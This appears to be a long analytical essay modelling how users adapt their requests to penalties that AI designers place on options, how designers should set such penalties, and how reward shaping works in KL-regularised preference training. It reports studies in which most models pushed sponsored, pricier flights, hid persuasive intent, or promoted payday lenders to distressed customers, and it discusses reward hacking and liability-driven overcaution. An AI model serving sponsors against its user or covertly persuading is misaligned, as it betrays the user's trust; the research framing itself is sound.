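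So the user's ignorance of X does no harm on its own. The result requires that every penalty is finite, that the user knows all the penalties, and that the user can send any report. If γ(A) is infinite, the user can't cancel it, because they would have to report an infinite value for A and the agent would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. The user can still cancel the finite penalties and so get the best option in X that the agent doesn't refuse outright.

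"Lying" may be too strong a word for this kind of report. A person who writes "I know you tend to tone these down, so please make it sharper than you normally would" is openly adding γ to their request. The agent in the model responds the same way whether the extra points for A reflect the user's real feelings or an allowance for the agent's habits.

### When reports have a ceiling

The report u + γ gave A a value of 16. A user whose reports must lie between 0 and M, as they would on a rating scale, may not be able to go that high. Assume again that the user knows X and wants a particular option x. The strongest possible case for x gives it M and every other option 0. The agent then scores x at M − γ(x) and each rival y at −γ(y), so it returns x if M − γ(x) is at least −γ(y) for every rival. Rearranged, the condition is

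- γ(x) ≤ M + the smallest penalty among the other options in X.

If x fails this test, no other report will make the agent choose it, because any change to the report could only lower the score of x or raise the score of a rival. The options that pass are therefore exactly the implementable ones, meaning those the agent will choose under at least one permitted report. When the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent, so a user who cannot rely on it to break ties in their favour needs a strict inequality.

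The user's Stackelberg payoff is the highest u among the implementable options. Which options are implementable depends only on the penalties and M, not on the utility function. At least one option is always implementable, because the option with the smallest penalty passes the test even when M is 0.

In the example, A is implementable if M is at least 6. With M = 5, the user can get only B or C, so the Stackelberg payoff is 7, and an honest report achieves it. With M = 10, the user can get A, but an honest report already gives A the maximum value of 10, so the user has to underrate B. Similarly, a user rating hotels on a ten-point scale would have to underrate the others to get the one the agent is reluctant to book. In the example, A scores 10 − 6 = 4, so any value below 4 for B works.

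#### A ceiling and a hidden feasible set

If X is hidden as well, the user needs a report that fits on the scale and ranks every option correctly after the agent subtracts the penalties. Such a report exists whenever the largest and smallest penalties across all conceivable options differ by less than M. The user adds γ to a scaled-down copy of u, then shifts the result so that nothing falls below 0. With M = 10, the user can report 10 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C. The agent's scores are then 4, 2.5 and 0, which is half of each option's lead over C in utility. The ranking is therefore correct for every X.

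Shrinking u can make the agent's mistakes more harmful to the user. If the agent may return any option whose score is within δ of the best, a user who sends this report can lose up to 2δ, because one unit of utility counts for only half a unit of score. The report also puts A ahead of B by just 1.5, whereas a user who knew X could give B and C zero and put A ahead by 4. Because the scale is bounded, guarding against a hidden X leaves less room to guard against the agent's mistakes.

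*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a more general result on such margins. In its model, a leader adjusts the rewards of a follower that plans over many steps but optimises only approximately. The leader can lose at most a share of the payoff proportional to τ/b, where τ measures how far the follower departs from exact optimisation and b is how much worse its next-best plan is than its best. This bound holds only if small changes to the rewards would leave the follower's best plan unchanged. A user who isn't sure how precisely an agent follows instructions should therefore want the agent to favour the user's preferred option by more than a narrow margin.

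### When one request covers good and bad options alike

A ceiling limits how strongly a user can express a preference. Reports can also be too coarse to distinguish options the user values differently, and then a hidden X leaves the user much worse off.

As another illustration, suppose a user has a legal question. The agent can always give B, a short general answer with u = 7 and γ = 0. With probability q it can also give A, a detailed answer about the user's own case, with u = 10 and γ = 12, a penalty the designer set high out of nervousness about specific legal advice. With probability 1 − q, the only alternative to B is D, a long answer full of padding, with u = 0 and γ = 1. The user knows the penalties but can't tell which alternative is available. The user can either give the true values or ask for a longer answer, which adds the same bonus t to both A and D.

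The agent scores A at 10 + t − 12 = t − 2, D at t − 1, and B at 7. The bonus t must be at least 9 for A to beat B, but only 8 for D to beat B, so any bonus large enough for A is also large enough for D. The user's choices at q = 0.8 compare as follows, with t = 10 as the exaggerated request.

| Report | Payoff if A is feasible | Payoff if D is feasible | Average at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (t = 0) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
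| Exaggeration (t = 10) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Unrestricted report u + γ | 10 | 7 | 9.4 |

Exaggeration yields 10q on average, so it beats telling the truth when q is above 0.7. The user still gets 1.4 less than they could with a report that treated A and D separately. The shortfall is largest, at 2.1, when q = 0.7.

The user loses only because they both don't know X and can ask only for length. A user who knew X but could ask only for length would add the bonus when A was available, leave it out when D was available, and average 9.4. A user who did not know X but could ask for "detail about my case" and "length" separately would also average 9.4.

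Moderate exaggeration is the worst choice. With a bonus of 8.5, D beats B but A does not, so the user gets 7 when A is feasible and 0 when D is, an average of 5.6. A user who started with an honest request and gradually exaggerated more would see no change at first, then a drop, and might well give up before reaching a bonus large enough to beat honesty on average. Even with that larger bonus, one answer in five is worthless, so a user who cares most about the worst case should tell the truth here, which guarantees 7.

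Sometimes the user has to understate a preference instead. Suppose a user wants an email and can report only a weight w between 0 and 1 for humour, which leaves 1 − w for professionalism. The agent can write a funny draft (10 for humour, 0 for professionalism), a formal one (0 and 10) or a balanced one (7 and 7), and the designer has put a penalty of 1 on only the balanced draft. The user's true weight is 0.65, so the balanced draft is worth 7 to them, the funny one 6.5 and the formal one 3.5.

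After the penalty, the agent scores the balanced draft at 6 whatever weight w the user reports, the funny one at 10w and the formal one at 10(1 − w). The user gets the funny draft by reporting honestly or by overstating their taste for humour. To get the balanced draft, they must report a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4, the agent returns the formal draft, which this user likes least. Always asking for more than one wants would therefore be a bad rule. The right distortion depends on which options the agent penalises, so a user needs to know something about the penalties to work it out.

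### How coarse are real reports?

The model assumes that the user knows u and could in principle write it down. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests how well people do this in a simple setting. In the study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 matched 71% of the new choices when it had only the written instructions. The same model matched 74% when it had only the 13 earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough for it to do as well as it did with the instructions.

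The gap is only three percentage points, and it seems to come from people's trouble finding the right words. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions, an agent that followed them did about as well as the one with the choice data, so words could evidently carry the information. About half of the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter communicated better through instructions, and the rest did equally well with either. When participants had to hand the decisions to one of the two agents, they picked the better one no more reliably than chance.

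These participants had no penalty to cancel. They were trying to tell the truth about gambles described by a few numbers each, and the agent had no evident reason to resist it. Reporting u + γ for a document or a holiday is harder, since the user must get u right and then correct for γ. Some people will leave out whole features of what they want, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that this kind of restriction could be very harmful.

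A user can also report what they want through their actions. Recommender systems, for example, infer it from what people watch or listen to. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who lead a Stackelberg game against an algorithm that maximises engagement. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long the engagement lasts. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The platform earns more from the singer's songs because the person listens to them for longer.

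This user's honest behaviour leads to the wrong recommendations. If the singer holds their attention for 10 minutes on average and calm music for 4, and the user accepts both, the algorithm will keep playing the singer. For calm music to hold more of their attention on average, the user must keep accepting it and accept the singer's songs less than 40% of the time. By refusing songs they would have enjoyed, the user exaggerates their preference for calm music and gives up some pleasure now in the hope of better recommendations later.

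Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Below a critical horizon, which can be long, users end up following the algorithm, although they are nominally the leaders. Giving users another way to signal shortens this horizon considerably. A button with no other function would be enough if it took a little effort to press, because users could press it to show disinterest without turning the music off. In the legal example, the equivalent would be a second word that distinguished detail from length.

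The algorithm in Shirali's model cannot observe a user's strategy directly and has to infer it from large amounts of data. It also cannot distinguish between types of users at first, so how hard a user must work to stand out depends on how other users behave. The legal client did not have to stand out from other users, because the agent responded only to that client's report.

### When the user does not know the penalties

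Designers rarely publish anything like γ, so most users have to guess at it. If there were no limit on the values a user could report, and the penalties were finite, even a user who knew nothing about γ would lose little. The user could multiply every value by a large number k and report ku. The user then loses at most G/k in utility, where G is the difference between the largest and smallest penalties on X. In the three-option example, an honest report gives the agent scores of 4 for A and 7 for B. Tripling all the values changes these to 24 and 21, so the agent returns A, as it would for any k above 2.

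This trick relies on the agent taking the scale of a report literally. Writing "extremely important" ten times in a prompt is unlikely to have ten times the effect, and if a user stresses everything, the emphasis may stop working. It is therefore more plausible to assume some limit like M.

An estimate of the penalties can help instead. Suppose the user reports u + g, where g estimates γ to within e on every option. The agent then maximises u + g − γ, which differs from u by at most e, so the 2ε bound limits the user's loss to 2e for every X. If the user knows only that γ(A) lies between 4 and 8, a guess of 6 gives A a score between 8 and 12, which is always higher than B's 7. The guess could be too low by almost 3 before the user lost anything.

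Guessing high is not safe, because compensating for a nonexistent penalty can be as harmful as ignoring a real one. If the user adds 6 to an option that is worth 5 and has no penalty, the agent scores it at 11 and prefers it to B.

#### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious user may want the best possible guarantee. Suppose M = 10 and the user knows that X contains A, B and C, that γ(A) is between 4 and 12, and that γ(B) and γ(C) are each between 0 and 2. The boldest report gives A all 10 points and the others none. If γ(A) is 12, the agent rejects A and chooses between B and C by penalty alone. If C has the lower penalty, the agent returns C and the user gets 2.

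A better, more cautious report gives A 10 points, B 3 and C none. B then scores at least 1 and C at most 0, so the agent never chooses C and the user gets at least 7. The agent still chooses A if A's penalty is low enough, but over a narrower range of penalties than under the bold report. If γ(B) and γ(C) are both 1, the agent chooses A under the bold report whenever γ(A) is below 11, but under the cautious report only when γ(A) is below 8.

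The same reasoning gives the highest payoff the user can guarantee on a scale from 0 to M, provided that X is known and each penalty can take any value in its range independently of the others. For a target level t, call an option acceptable if it is worth at least t. The user can guarantee t exactly when

- the highest possible penalty of some acceptable option is at most M plus the lowest possible penalty of any unacceptable option.

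In the worst case, every acceptable option has its highest possible penalty and every other option has its lowest. No report can secure t in this case unless the condition holds. If it does hold, giving M to all the acceptable options and 0 to the rest secures t in every case. In the example, the user cannot guarantee t = 10 because A's penalty could be 12, which is more than 10 + 0. For t = 7, the condition holds because B's penalty is at most 2.

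A user doesn't need to give every acceptable option the full M. In the example, doing so would give A and B 10 points each, and the agent would always return B because A's penalty is certain to be higher. The report with 3 points for B has the same guarantee but makes it possible for the agent to return A. A cautious user should therefore give the other acceptable options only enough points to rule out the bad ones, and use the rest of the scale to favor the best one.

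A cautious user names a fallback as well as a favourite. Asking the agent to "book the direct flight, and if you can't, the one with a short stop" protects the user better than exaggerating a preference for the direct flight. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a ticket with an extremely long layover. Exaggeration would not have helped this traveller, who needed to mark down flights with very long layovers.

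### An agent that does not take reports literally

Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent uses u′ exactly as stated. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should instead treat its stated objective as evidence of what the person wanted. The paper argues that people write an objective with certain situations in mind, and that it may be a poor guide in others. Its method infers the likely true objective from the stated one and the situations it was written for. In new situations, the agent plans cautiously where it is still uncertain what the person wanted.

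An agent of this kind could remove the loss in the legal example. If it knew that the client had asked for length hoping to get A, it would have good reason to doubt that the bonus also applied to a padded answer. It could then return A when A was available and B otherwise, which would raise the average from 8 to 9.4 without changing what the client can say.

But an agent that corrects for exaggeration can misjudge people who do not exaggerate. A report of 16 for A might come from a user who values it at 10 and has added 6 to cancel the penalty, or from one who values it at 16. An agent that corrected for the first user would underestimate how much the second values A. The designer faces the same ambiguity when choosing γ, since a penalty that was right for honest reports may be too small once users have learned to add it back.

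## How should a designer set penalties when users adapt to them?

A designer who chooses γ knows that some users will try to cancel it. A penalty that works well when users report honestly may have no effect on users who adapt, while a larger one may block people with good reasons for asking. Immorlica and colleagues leave the design of agents for strategic users as an open research question, but their model is simple enough to work out what a designer should do in small examples.

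### The three-stage problem

The designer fixes γ, the user then chooses a report u′ in view of γ, and the agent picks an option from X. Write D(x) for the value of option x to the designer. The problem is easiest to solve backwards:

- Agent: for each report u′, return x(u′, γ), the option in X that maximises u′(x) − γ(x).
- User: send the report that maximises u(x(u′, γ)).
- Designer: choose γ to maximise the average of D over all users, given the option each of them will end up with.

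Suppose the designer cares about both users and third parties, so that D = u − h, where h(x) is the harm option x does to others. If every user reports sincerely, the designer should set γ equal to h. The agent then maximises u − h, which is the designer's objective, whatever X contains. The penalty works like a pollution tax, since a user gets a harmful option only if its benefit to them outweighs the harm.

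But a polluter has to pay the tax, whereas a user who reports u + γ loses nothing to the penalty. If every user adapts, knows X and can report values from 0 to M, each gets their favourite implementable option. The penalties then determine only which options are implementable. The designer could achieve the same result with two penalty levels, zero for the options to allow and any value above M for the rest.

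An example from Immorlica and colleagues shows how an intermediate penalty can fail. A designer wants an email assistant to play down humour unless the user specifically requests it, and puts a penalty of 0.2 on the funny draft. The agent can write either a funny or a professional draft, and it writes the funny one when the user's stated weight on humour is above 0.8. A strategic user with even a slight preference for the funny draft will state a weight above 0.8, so the threshold no longer separates users who really want humour from those who only slightly prefer it.

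### Why designers and users want different things

A user may want a false review of a rival's restaurant, which would help the user and hurt the rival. Designers also face legal and reputational risks that users do not share. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. A company with that experience might penalise specific answers even where most customers would accept some risk of error. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says its aims include serving users and developers, preventing serious harm and maintaining its "license to operate", and acknowledges that these can conflict.

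Another reason is the cost of alignment. In *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024), better alignment benefits the user but takes effort that the developer would rather avoid, so the user has to pay for it. If the developer does not mind risk, the user can get the right level of effort without observing it by letting the developer keep all the benefits in return for a fixed fee. Ordinary chatbot users can't negotiate a contract like that.

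Revenue is another consideration. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for parties such as model providers and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while appearing to work only for its user. They argue that less sophisticated users are more exposed to this influence, because people with more skill and resources can customise their agents or take countermeasures. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still serve one group at another's expense.

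The formal model treats all these motives alike because each one changes D, but their implications for users differ greatly. Users have more reason to tolerate a penalty that prevents harm to others than one designed to sell airline tickets.

### What a moderate penalty does

In the earlier example, options A, B and C are worth 10, 7 and 2 to the user, and reports are limited to the range from 0 to 10. B and C have no penalty, and the designer chooses the penalty on A.

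| Penalty on A | Sincere user gets | Strategic user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | A (10) | A (10) |
| Between 3 and 10 | B (7) | A (10) |
| Above 10 | B (7) | B (7) |

The earlier penalty of 6 lowers the sincere user's payoff by 3 and doesn't affect the strategic user's. With a penalty of 12, even the strongest report leaves A at −2, so both users get B. A designer who wants to block A should set the penalty somewhat above 10, in case the agent makes small errors.

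A moderate penalty therefore falls only on people who say what they want. That may be unfair, but it can be useful if some users need A much more than others. Suppose A is worth 10 to everyone, and B is worth 7 to half of the users but only 1 to the other half. Each use of A does harm of 8 to third parties. Allowing A freely gives users an average gain of 6 and others a loss of 8, for a total of −2. Blocking A gives 0. If all users are sincere and the penalty is 8, the agent returns A only to those who gain 9 from it, and the average total is 0.5.

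This advantage shrinks as more users adapt. If a share s of each group adapts strategically, those users all get A, and the total becomes 0.5 − 2.5s. Once more than one user in five adapts, the designer would do better to block A entirely, although that also denies it to people for whom the benefit exceeds the harm.

### When is a prohibition better?

Often the harm depends on who is asking. A detailed answer about medication might help a nurse and also help someone who wants to poison a relative. Suppose that A is worth 3 more than B to every user, that a share L of requests for A are legitimate, and that each of the others causes harm H if the agent grants it. A share s of legitimate users adapt to penalties, and so does a share r of misusers. If the designer counts the gains of legitimate users and the harm to victims, but not the gains of misusers, the average results compared with blocking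 A are:

- penalty below 3: 3L − H(1 − L),
- penalty between 3 and 10: 3Ls − H(1 − L)r,
- penalty above 10: 0.

When the two groups are equally likely to adapt, the middle line is s times the top line, so it lies between the top line and 0. A moderate penalty is then never the best choice. The designer should allow A if the legitimate benefits outweigh the harm and prohibit it otherwise. The table gives the results when 90% of requests are legitimate.

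| Legitimate users who adapt | Misusers who adapt | Harm H | Allow A | Moderate penalty | Prohibit A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | −1.3 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 30% | 90% | 20 | 0.7 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 40 | −1.3 | 0.82 | 0 |

The third row is probably the most worrying. People with a harmful purpose may try harder than people with a casual question, in which case a moderate penalty turns away most legitimate users but few misusers. It then does worse than either no penalty or a ban. The last row shows the opposite case, where legitimate users find it easier to get through. A moderate penalty can beat both alternatives only if legitimate users are more likely to adapt than misusers, at least when everyone gains the same amount from A.

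The best policy depends on the size of the harm as well as the share of legitimate requests. Nine requests in ten are legitimate in every row, yet the best policy changes when the harm rises from 20 to 40. For a catastrophic harm of 10,000, allowing A would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 3 requests in 10,000 were harmful. A designer can rarely measure a rate that low, so there is a reasonable case for prohibiting options with catastrophic harms, even though the ban will sometimes stop a researcher with a good reason to ask.

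### Penalties that earn money

The same model covers sponsorship if an agent that favours a sponsor's product is treated as giving that product a negative penalty, which is a bonus the user did not ask for. Sponsorship is already a practical concern, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*).

Wu and colleagues tested how language models handle such a conflict in a simulated flight-booking service. The system prompt, the standing instructions a deploying company gives a model, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than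 half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how current products behave.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Instructions did not always remove the bias toward sponsored flights. When the system prompt told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, they often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials, a higher rate than without the instruction.

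Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, and added a version in which the user asked for a neutral comparison of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. In the basic version, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user made these requests, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. Telling GPT-4o through the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, so the user's requests worked better than the company's instruction.

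Maier and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the comparison table, but the request also told the model how to choose. A request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, lowered the rate to 2.4% in the open models. The users who escaped the effect of the bonus had reported u more precisely than those who only asked for help getting to Mumbai. The experiment does not show how well this would work for someone who also cares about comfort or baggage and would find it harder to state a rule. The sponsored rate is also hard to measure. It was 47%, 65% or 71% in the same set of replies, depending on which language model graded them, although the rates after the user's request stayed low under all three graders.

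#### Do users notice?

Users can adapt to a penalty or bonus only if they suspect it exists. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, a fifth of which was randomly designated as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top of its results, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade participants to pick them, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When told to hide its intent, the chatbot persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but participants' average score for identifying the promoted books was only 9.5%.

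These results measure influence rather than loss to users, which may have been small. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and participants who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the rest to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Some may have come to want the book because of the conversation, a possibility the model excludes by fixing u. Still, the low detection rates suggest that few people would be strategic users of such a service. The main obstacle was noticing the bias, since most of those who noticed one in the openly persuasive chatbot could say which books it favoured.

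An agent can also influence a user's report through the questions it asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping agent chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted to favour that product. The targeted question made the result worse for the simulated shopper in 12 of 40 cases and better in none. The test was small and had no human shoppers, but it suggests a weakness in the three-stage problem, which assumes that users write their reports without the agent's help.

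A designer who wants revenue has a reason to prefer moderate penalties, which rarely suit a designer who wants to prevent misuse. Suppose a company earns 1 from every user who stays and another 2 if the user takes B, which is sponsored. Half of the users are strategic and will leave if they cannot get A. The other half are sincere and always stay. With no penalty on A, the company earns 1 per user. Blocking A raises this to 1.5, because the sincere users take B and the strategic users leave. A penalty of 6 on A raises it to 2, because the sincere users still take B, while the strategic users adapt to the penalty, get A and stay.

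Not every advertising scheme has to work this way. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a platform that chooses how strongly each advertiser may influence an answer to maximise the sum of advertiser value and user satisfaction. Pushy answers annoy users, so the strongest influence is often not the best. But this platform values user satisfaction for its own sake. A company that cared about it only to keep customers would have less reason to protect users who never notice the influence.

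### How developers' published rules compare

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave. Neither contains a penalty function, so the comparison with γ here is an interpretation.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. Neither users nor developers (the companies and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models) can override the hard rules. Each rule or instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. For example, the model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user says. A default rule discourages abuse, but the model should generally agree if a user asks it to make fun of them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories where it should refuse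 or give a safer form of answer.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models (discussed in Frazier, 2026). It distinguishes three kinds of principals: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and end users. It lists some things that Claude should never do, but relies more on explained priorities and judgement than on rules. Operators can adjust many of Claude's default behaviours, and users can adjust some of them within the operators' limits. The constitution also warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" (quoted in The Decoder). In the terms of this model, that is a warning against setting γ to protect the company at the expense of people with ordinary questions.

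Outside readers disagree with the companies' emphasis in places. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as giving Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of operators and users. But a company whose instructions take precedence need not put its own interests first, since it can use its authority to protect users from the businesses that deploy its models.

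A hard rule resembles a penalty above the ceiling, because no report is strong enough to overcome it. A default that a user can change with a plain request is more like a penalty below 3 in the example, which a sincere user overcomes without exaggerating. This division avoids much of the middle range, where only strategic users get what they want. But a default helps only people who know they can change it. For anyone else it works like a moderate penalty, so publishing the rules helps users who would otherwise have been too sincere to get around them. Cases that the documents leave to the model's judgement may still fall in the middle range, and a model's actual penalties also depend on its training.

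Levels of authority make the answer depend on who gives an instruction as well as on its content, which a penalty on options does not do. For example, a company that runs a service for nurses could turn on detailed answers about medication. If 60% of legitimate users and only 20% of misusers had access through such services, the result would match the last row of the earlier table, where a policy between allowing A and prohibiting it was best.

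The deploying company can also abuse this authority. In the flight experiments, the instruction to favour sponsors came through the system prompt, which is also where a medical service would explain that its users are nurses. Hard rules that bind operators therefore help protect users as well as third parties. Wu and colleagues tested a case where such a rule would have helped. They asked models to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans can trap borrowers in debt, to a customer in financial trouble if doing so was necessary for the customer's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, while every other model promoted the lenders more than 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 trials, and argue that people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers. Advice on how to write a better request would do little to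 help those customers.

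## What reward should a language model be trained on if training itself pulls away from the user?

A developer has to train a language model rather than write a penalty function into it directly, and the usual training method adds a penalty that discourages responses that were rare before training. So even a developer who cares only about the user has to account for a γ. In this game, the developer is the leader, who chooses a reward, and the training procedure is the follower. The best reward is usually not the user's true utility, much as an honest report was not always best for a user at the time of use.

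### Preference training as a follower

For each prompt, a language model gives every possible response a probability. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. The developer then adjusts the language model, known in this setting as the policy, to maximise

- expected reward − β × KL(policy, base model).

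The base model is the language model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term grows as the policy moves away from the base model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers include this term to keep the model fluent, since a policy that maximises a score without it can end up producing high-scoring nonsense.

Write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the base model, π(y) for its probability after training and r(y) for its reward. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. Exactly one policy maximises the objective:

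- π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

The formula gives the follower's best response to any reward. To see how far the follower's objective agrees with the user's, split the logarithm in the divergence. The follower maximises the average of r(y) − γ(y), with

- γ(y) = β × log(1/π₀(y)),

plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. With β = 1, a response that the base model gives 60% of the time has a penalty of 0.5, and one that it gives 10% of the time has a penalty of 2.3. Nobody sets these penalties one by one. If the base model tends to pad its answers, concise answers are rare, so they carry a large penalty even if every user prefers them.

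The entropy term keeps the follower from settling on a single response. In the delegated-search model, a user who reports u + γ gets the best available option every time. Here, setting r = u + γ makes each response's probability proportional to exp(u(y)/β), so bad responses still have some probability. The developer could always do better by exaggerating more, so there is no best reward unless rewards are bounded. Suppose they must lie between 0 and B. Only the width of this range matters, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

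### The best reward under a ceiling

Assume for now that the developer knows u. The user's expected utility U is the sum of π(y)u(y) over all responses. If the developer raises r(y) slightly and leaves the other rewards alone, then

- π(y) rises at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y))/β,
- π(z), for every other response z, falls at the rate π(y)π(z)/β.

Weighting these changes by utility and adding them up gives

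- dU/dr(y) = (π(y)/β) × (u(y) − U).

The sign depends only on whether y is better or worse than what the user currently gets on average. If y is better, the developer should keep raising its reward until it reaches B. If y is worse, the developer should lower its reward to 0. The best reward is therefore

- r(y) = B if u(y) > U,
- r(y) = 0 if u(y) < U,

where U is the average that the user attains under this same reward. A response exactly at U may have any reward in the range.

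The rule looks circular, because the threshold depends on the average and the average depends on the threshold. But only one threshold m is consistent with it. Let k = exp(B/β), the factor by which the full reward multiplies a response's weight. Then m solves

- Σ π₀(y) w(y) (u(y) − m) = 0,

where w(y) is k for responses worth at least m and 1 for the rest. The left side falls continuously as m rises, so it crosses zero once, and a computer can find the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval.

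Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the same rule in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The leader in their game is a reward provider who maximises the user's expected utility. Their proof uses the same derivative, then checks the limits at 0 and B. The proof assumes a finite number of possible responses, which is true of any model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length.

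Suppose the base model gives three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these responses are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 to the user, and β = B = 1.

| Reward | Worst (0.2) | Middle (0.5) | Best (1.0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.370 |
| True utility | 0.489 | 0.330 | 0.181 | 0.444 |
| True utility, stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 0.459 | 0.334 | 0.208 | 0.466 |
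| 1 for the best response only | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.232 | 0.462 |
| Threshold: 1 for the middle and the best | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.474 |

The threshold reward should go only to responses worth more than the resulting average, and it does, since 0.5 and 1.0 are above 0.474 and 0.2 is below it. Rewarding only the best response doesn't meet this condition, because the middle response is also worth more than the resulting average of 0.462. About three quarters of the gain over training on the true utility comes from using the whole reward range, since the true utilities start at 0.2 and leave the bottom fifth unused.

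Training on the threshold reward makes the user's favourite response less likely than training on the true utility does, but it raises the user's average utility by moving probability from the worst response to the middle one. A user who asks for four responses and keeps the best would do slightly better if the model were trained on the true utility (0.758 against 0.748). The theorem covers only a user who takes the first response.

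In an example from Wang and colleagues, a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, training on the user's true utility gives the user an average utility of 1.23, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 gives 1.69. The comparison is a little unfair because the second reward has a higher maximum. Rewards of 0 and 2 would give 1.45, so about half of the improvement comes from raising the maximum from 2 to 3.

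### Why keep the ceiling low?

In the three-response example, raising the ceiling B always helps the user. Once B exceeds about 1.28, the best reward singles out the favourite response, and the user gets 0.616 at B = 2 and 0.960 at B = 5. If the developer knew u, it would make B as large as possible.

The case for a low ceiling is that a reward model only estimates u, so optimizing it too hard can lead to reward hacking. With rewards between 0 and B, no response can become more than k times as likely as it was under the base model. As with a quantilizer, the policy's average error is then at most k times the base model's. With β = 1, k is about 2.7 when B = 1 and about 148 when B = 5, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use.

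Wang and colleagues also bound the divergence from the base model for methods that steer a model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their bound is T × B/β, where T is the number of tokens in the response. With B = 15, β = 2 and T = 128, the bound is 960, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

Their experimental evidence for a ceiling is stronger. They steered Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an uncapped reward and gradually lowered β. The reward model's scores rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 lowered the scores but prevented this decline.

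### How the threshold reward performed

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues used inference-time alignment, which changes token probabilities as a model generates text and leaves its parameters alone. They used two existing methods: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS), which applies the reward model to the most likely next tokens, and controlled decoding, which uses a separate network to predict the finished response's reward. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies, and SHP, a collection of Reddit posts with replies. Public reward models served as proxies for u.

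Under the exact rule, a tiny difference in score can move a response's reward from 0 to B, so the researchers used an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold instead. When B was large, very steep curves did worse than gentler ones.

They compared this reward with the unshaped one and with two simple rescalings. Min-max rescales the scores of a sample of responses to run from 0 to B, and mean-std measures each score in standard deviations from the sample average. The table gives average rewards on 1,000 test prompts. It omits controlled decoding on Llama, which brought no improvement even with the unshaped reward.

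| Setting | Base model | Unshaped | Min-max | Mean-std | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
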